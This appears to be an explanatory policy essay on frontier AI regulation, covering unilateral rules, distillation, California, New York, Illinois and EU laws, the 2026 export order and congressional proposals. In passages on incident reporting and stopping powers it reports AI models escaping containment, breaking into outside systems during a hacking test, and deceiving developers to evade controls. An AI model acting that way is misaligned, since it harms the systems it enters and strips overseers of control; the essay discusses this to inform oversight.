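In the strongest version of this argument, Koonin writes that supervisors have power over banks because a bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. He argues that an AI laboratory that disliked its supervisor could move abroad or publish its model. Democratic countries would obey their own rules while authoritarian rivals kept developing AI, so he calls one-sided regulation "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution".

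He supports this with the history of arms control and climate treaties, but offers no example of an AI developer that moved or fell behind because of a rule. Moving would also be harder than he suggests. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Koonin thinks a credit card and a cloud account would be enough for a determined developer, but they would only give that developer last year's capabilities, not those of frontier models. Rules can also apply to foreign companies. The EU's AI Act covers any developer that sells its model in Europe, including a Chinese one.

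Events since 2023 give his argument little support. China requires approval before a company launches a public chatbot, yet its developers are the closest rivals to the American ones. The United States has had no binding federal duties for frontier developers since January 2025, yet its developers have no comfortable lead. Epoch AI found that open models, the best of them Chinese, trailed the leading models by an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. But no country has yet held back its best developers for long, so his argument has not had a hard test.

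In June 2026 the United States restricted exports of Claude Fable 5. *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (Lambert, 2026) describes the restriction as an effective ban. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 while the industry was still reeling, and Lambert thought the company was eager to exploit ill feeling towards Anthropic. Z.ai must have trained the model before the restriction, so the episode shows how quickly a rival can court frustrated customers, but not that the rule improved the rival's technology. The strongest American models remained ahead, and CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the best American models.

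The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Chinese developers are short of them. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko explains that Moonshot would still give the model away because other companies can then run it on their own chips, which spreads Kimi further than Moonshot could by itself. If so, export controls slow Chinese developers but also give them a reason to publish their weights, which a regulator worried about misuse would want to avoid.

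Chip controls do not stop a developer from opening ordinary customer accounts, asking an American model millions of questions and training its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Many developers use distillation on their own models, and it is not itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing products. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

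OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in early 2025. If these suspicions are right, copying could help explain how Chinese models narrowed the gap so quickly, but outsiders do not know how much of their progress came from it.

Whether Chinese developers depend on distilling American models matters for regulation as well as for trade. If they do, they cannot go far beyond the best American model they can query, so an American rule that delayed a release would also delay the copies and preserve the lead. If they could have made the same progress alone, every month of American delay would shorten the lead by a month. A two-month review would then remove about two thirds of the lead, using Raschka's figure of 93 days. People who blame distillation for China's progress therefore have less reason than others to fear that a delay would let China overtake the United States.

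### Which proposals depend on keeping others out

Whether a rule needs foreign cooperation depends partly on the danger it addresses. A terrorist will choose the least protected model available, so safeguards at four companies achieve little once a fifth publishes an equally capable model. Accidents are different because each developer's precautions reduce the total risk. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each of five developers has a 2% chance a year of losing control of a model badly enough to cause a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%. If rules cut the risk to 0.5% at three of the companies and the other two ignore them, the total falls to about 5.4%. A country can therefore gain from supervising its own developers even if no other country does the same.

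| Proposal from 2023 | What it needs from other developers | How it fares if rivals are a few months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite halt, or a monopoly for MAGIC | Lasting exclusion | Fails unless every country able to build such models takes part |
| Six-month pause | That nobody overtakes in the meantime | Would be longer than the present lead in general ability, unless rivals depend on copying |
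| Licensing to prevent misuse | A delay | Gives defenders some months to prepare, then loses most of its effect |
| Licensing to prevent accidents | Nothing | Still lowers the risk from licensed developers |
| Baseline rules and voluntary commitments | Nothing | Still inform officials and improve security at home |
| Liability and rules for uses | Nothing, if a court can reach the company responsible | Still work against domestic companies, but not against anonymous users of a published model |
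| Certification of countries | Enough members to make exclusion costly | Weak if China stays out |

The critics' objection therefore holds against any plan to keep a dangerous ability in a few hands permanently, but not against all regulation, since most of the baseline rules never depended on such control. The objection partly applies to licensing. A licence that delays a dangerous model by several months can be worth having, but only if somebody uses the time to repair software or secure DNA suppliers.

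National licensing would gain much more time than it does now if a shortage of chips slowed Chinese developers until the best open models were more than a year behind. It would also help if China stopped its companies from publishing the weights of dangerous models.

A long American slowdown would be the clearest test of Koonin's argument that one-sided rules give away the lead. If Chinese models stalled soon afterwards, copying would look like the main source of their progress, and the United States would lose little by being cautious. If they kept improving and passed the American models, Koonin would be right. If an open-weight model shows a new dangerous ability before any closed model does, defenders will get no head start in preparing for it.

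## Are reporting duties enough, or must government be able to stop a model?

Under a reporting duty, a developer must tell officials about a danger but decides for itself what to do. In 2023, supporters of baseline rules thought this was enough to start with, while supporters of licensing wanted officials to decide. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since passed laws based on reporting, and only the EU's lets officials take a frontier model off the market. The American government nevertheless used its powers over exports to stop two models in June 2026.

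### The bill California rejected

California's legislature passed a stronger bill in 2024. SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing. It forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage, though it did not require them to get a licence. It also required them to hire an outside auditor every year and to be able to shut the model down completely. If a violation caused harm or threatened public safety, the attorney general could ask a court to stop the developer and to fine it up to 10% of the cost of the training compute.

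Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He thought it too stringent and one-size-fits-all, according to *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*. In his veto message he argued that a small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one, so a law aimed at expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when companies used them for basic tasks.

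Newsom's point about small models was sound, but it was a reason to cover more models, not fewer. It probably wasn't the main reason for his veto, because the law he signed a year later has the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The duties changed much more than the threshold. Newsom had asked a group of researchers for an alternative, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended "trust but verify", an approach in which companies choose how to manage their risks and disclose what they do, and public bodies check their claims.

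Wiener built SB 53 on this idea, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. It leaves out SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, its shutdown requirement, its annual audit and its approach to liability, the last of which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts among the earlier bill's most controversial parts. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the new bill too. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* gives a more favorable account, in which the state chose disclosure over control to collect the information that later laws will need.

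### What the laws require

New York took a similar path. In June 2025 its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which included a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, and the amended law closely follows SB 53. The negotiations also removed a requirement for outside audits. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes this partly to heavy influence from the industry. Illinois included an audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 despite fierce lobbying against it, which Anthropic and OpenAI did not join.

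| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act, systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Much the same | Much the same | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, or of others the Commission names |
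| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; protect whistleblowers | Much the same, plus filings with a new oversight office | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit | Test the model, reduce its risks and keep it secure |
| Main deadline | Report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report incidents within 72 hours | File and publish the audit results within 30 days | Report serious incidents "without undue delay"; a voluntary code says 2 to 15 days |
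| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Can officials block a release? | No | No | No | Not in advance, but the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

The three state laws address disasters. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. It lists a model "evading the control" of its developer as one of the causes. Illinois requires companies to state in their frameworks the thresholds at which they consider a capability dangerous and how they protect unreleased weights. Companies must publish any important change, with their reasons, within 30 days, according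 to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

These laws make the promises in a company's safety framework legally binding. In California, a large developer breaks the law if it violates its own framework or lies about a catastrophic risk. But the company still writes the framework. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the Illinois auditors must be independent and have expertise in frontier safety, but their main job is to check whether the company complies with the law and its own standards. A developer with a lax framework could therefore pass every year.

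California's fines are also small. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue earns in less than 18 hours. New York can fine a company up to $3 million for a repeat violation. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, which would be $1.5 billion on revenue of $50 billion.

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, nonetheless considers compulsory transparency the right place to start. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The trouble with compute thresholds supports this, because if legislators struggle to keep a single number up to date, they would find it even harder to maintain detailed rules on how to test a model. This is a reason to start with transparency, but it does not show that transparency is enough.

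There has been little time for enforcement. New York and Illinois cannot act before 2027, and the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Only California's attorney general has had full enforcement powers since January 2026.

### What the duties revealed in 2026

The break-ins of 2026 were an unplanned test of the reporting duties. The public learned of the main cases from the companies. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, and Anthropic disclosed its four cases between 30 July and 9 September.

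Two earlier incidents came to light more slowly. One, in May, involved RubyGems, a public code library for the Ruby programming language. The other, in June, was a breach of an Australian government health portal. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the Australian one.

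OpenAI may not have had to report either, because the EU's duty applies only to "serious" incidents. The AI Act defines these as incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A model that enters a company's computers, copies a few files and gets caught may cause none of these. The Institute for Law and AI thinks this legal uncertainty may partly explain the silence. It wants regulators to interpret the definition according to its purpose and give companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

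SB 53 has a similar gap. Developers must report a catastrophe, or any theft of model weights or loss of control that kills or injures someone. The only near miss they must report is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They need not report even this if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

OpenAI could argue that the July escape fell outside the law because it happened during a test of hacking. The state could reply that the test was meant to measure hacking skill, not whether the agents would escape. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed a report, because California keeps incident reports confidential. The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing an anonymised annual summary in January 2027.

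As far as outsiders can tell, companies' voluntary disclosures informed the public more than the reporting duties did. Legislators could close much of the gap by requiring a report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on putting SB 53 into practice, also says that California must ensure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Even with better reports, the developer would still decide how to respond to an incident.

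### The export order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump, whose administration had seemed the least likely government to stop a model, signed an order that set up a voluntary review. Developers could give officials access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the order expressly creates no compulsory licence.

Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that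 one of the officials involved told Axios they had earlier asked the company to pause the release but failed to persuade it.

The reason seems to have been a tip from another company. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, reports that this company apparently warned officials that foreign adversaries could bypass the models' limits on finding software flaws. The government had not begun its own classified testing. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns with Anthropic.

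The legal basis was shaky. Export law covers technology that someone sends abroad or reveals to a foreigner. An essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that a model's future answers do not exist yet, and that the department had said potential access does not count as a release. The department might have listed the models themselves as controlled goods, but in May 2025 it had cancelled the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

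Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the order a "standardless export letter" that rested on disputed technical facts and personality conflicts. At the time, Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting, which made it harder to believe that safety was the only motive.

The order also influenced other companies. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations vetted by the government, because of pressure from the administration. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the outcome de facto licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. The government finished its review framework in August but kept it private, and in October Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which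 models it covered.

This arrangement has features that critics of licensing feared in 2023, such as delay and official discretion, but lacks the published tests and right of appeal that supporters wanted. An American president can evidently stop a closed model within hours, so if Congress refuses to write a law about stopping models, it may be choosing an improvised power over a regulated one.

### What Congress has considered

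Most of the federal proposals of 2026 fall between baseline rules and licensing. They would let developers proceed unless someone in government has a reason to stop them, rather than requiring permission for every model.

The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, grew out of a nearly 300-page discussion draft. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* describes duties that increase with a developer's size. Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Large developers would also need a third party to certify that they follow their chosen safety frameworks. A licensed "independent verification organization" would judge whether the very largest developers' safety practices are good enough, which the Illinois audit does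 not do. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development or deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

After the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act and have a committee consider the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Members of both parties cited the same attack in a separate bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*).

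In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill in September. It would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not settled how strong this power would be or who would run the safety tests, and they had published no text, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Cruz joined the talks even though he had invited Sam Altman to condemn prior approval a year earlier.

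The companies disagree too. In June, OpenAI proposed that independent evaluators assess frontier models, but without the power to block a release. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed tests like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, after which the government could block or reverse a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls Anthropic's proposal a sharply different answer, and warns that the thresholds and assessors OpenAI's plan relies on mostly do not exist yet. Amodei said Anthropic had supported transparency laws because they had "felt like all that was possible", and that the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview had shown those laws were not enough.

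Anthropic then drafted a bill, which Politico obtained in October. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine each developer and its frontier models, and report any alarming risk within 72 hours of finishing the examination. To stop a release, the department would have to convince a federal judge that the model could cause at least $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure at least 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

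After June, Anthropic had an obvious interest in that last provision. The judge is a real safeguard against political favouritism, but a trial of technical evidence may be too slow for a fast-moving danger. The word "could" is a bigger problem than the $1 billion threshold, which TechSpot mocked by joking that $999 million in damage would apparently be fine. A model that is very good at hacking could do $1 billion in damage in some circumstances. Without a minimum probability, the test might cover every frontier model or depend on each judge's temperament.

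On 30 November Amodei published five principles that go further than this draft (Stanton 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test every such model. The government could block internal training as well as releases, under a defined procedure. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access.

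The remaining two principles concern speed. One would require a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The other would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Anthropic says it already waits 14 days before using a new model for such research, and that it has moved its next training run from November to January to improve security. The gap between 14 days and the proposed 60 to 90 gives some idea of how much Amodei thinks a company can do alone.

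| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what grounds | What could they stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Development or deployment |
| Homeland Security bill | The Department of Homeland Security | A system capable of catastrophic harm | The system itself |
| Senate talks | The government, with appeal to a federal court | A model judged unsafe | Release |
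| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A model that could cause $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries | Release |
| Amodei's principles | The government, by a defined procedure | Unacceptable risk to the public | Release, training and internal use |
| OpenAI's proposal | The evaluators could not | None | Nothing |

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their bill of September 2026 would ban superintelligence and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman object that the bill would require comprehensive government control over advanced computing.

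### State laws and the next Congress

A federal law might replace the state laws as well as add to them. The Senate bill would include this replacement, called preemption, and Trump has wanted it since before the states passed most of their rules. In December 2025 he signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week later. Illinois followed in July.

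Supporters of preemption complain that companies cannot follow fifty sets of rules. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (2025), Thierer urged Congress to adopt a single national policy quickly and stop what he called the "Europeanization" of American technology policy. States had considered nearly 1,200 AI bills and enacted 150 by July 2026, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026).

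The complaint is reasonable for AI rules in general but weak for frontier models. The same commentary describes the three frontier laws as an apparently coordinated set, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) says that New York harmonised its law with California's instead of adding to a patchwork. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three states also let developers meet certain duties by following equivalent federal standards, once those exist. A company that complies with one of these laws has therefore done most of the work of complying with the others.

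Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would let federal law preempt state law only if the federal law is strong, and only for the particular tasks it takes over. That seems a fair test. Giving up three state laws might be worthwhile if the federal government gained the power to stop dangerous models, which those laws lack. But a federal law that only required reporting would give the public little it does not already have, and preemption would prevent the states from trying anything stronger.

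Congress had enacted none of these proposals by the end of November 2026, and any bill not enacted by 3 January 2027 must be reintroduced. Democrats, who won both chambers in the midterm elections, take over that month. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, said AI would be a top priority. But Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that Trump would veto anything they passed, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful that Republicans would cooperate on safety.

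The new majority can obtain information sooner than it can enact legislation, because committees can demand documents and testimony without the president's signature. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts more congressional investigations. The law firm advises companies to make sure their voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators.

### What a power to stop would gain and cost

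OpenAI's second escape is the best argument for giving government the power to stop a model. Under a perfect reporting law, officials would have learned of the July break-in, but OpenAI would still have decided alone when it was safe to resume training, and in September that decision proved wrong. With the power to stop a model, officials could have kept training paused until somebody else had checked the repairs. The power would have to cover training and internal use, since neither escape involved a release.

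Supporters add that one careless company can cause a disaster even if the others behave well. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* therefore calls for the government's testing centre (CAISI) or licensed private auditors to check models before release. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts private checkers only if the government can always step in when they fail.

Opponents can point to the June order. Officials acted on a company's tip before their own tests were ready, withdrew two models from all customers for 18 days, and then allowed them back. There is no public evidence that the order prevented an attack. The Brennan Center asks who will have the final say on whether a model is safe, given that testing its hacking ability will rarely be straightforward. A government angry with a company could find a reason to fail its model. Statutory criteria and a judge would reduce this danger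 but would not improve the tests.

The effect of a power to block models would depend heavily on the accuracy of the tests, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose developers release 50 frontier models a year, one of them dangerous, and officials block any model that fails their tests. The tests catch a dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly flag a harmless one 10% of the time. In an average year, officials would block 0.8 dangerous models and 49 × 0.1 = 4.9 harmless ones, so about six of every seven blocked models would be harmless.

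If each mistake costs $100 million in delays, the total is $490 million a year. The power is still worth having if a dangerous model would do more than about $610 million in damage on average (490 ÷ 0.8), which is less than the $1 billion that the state laws treat as a catastrophe. But not every dangerous model will cause a disaster. If only one in ten would, and the disaster cost $1 billion, officials would prevent $80 million in damage a year at a cost of $490 million. If the disaster cost $10 billion, they would prevent $800 million a year, and the power would be worth having.

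The disagreement depends on three quantities: how often officials wrongly block a model, how often a dangerous model goes on to do harm, and how bad the harm is. Nobody can measure the worst disasters in advance, so people who take extinction seriously will accept many mistaken blocks. For lesser catastrophes, a good record of incidents would help a great deal in estimating these quantities. It would have to include near misses, what the company knew, what it did next and whether the problem came back.

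Reporting duties are probably enough if companies that report a danger nearly always stop and fix it. If several carry on and their models do harm, or restart too early as OpenAI did, government needs to be able to overrule them. The record of enforcement also matters. If the European Commission orders a developer to withdraw a model, independent testers could examine it afterwards and judge whether the Commission was right. Under Anthropic's draft, judges could similarly record how often the government's evidence held up.
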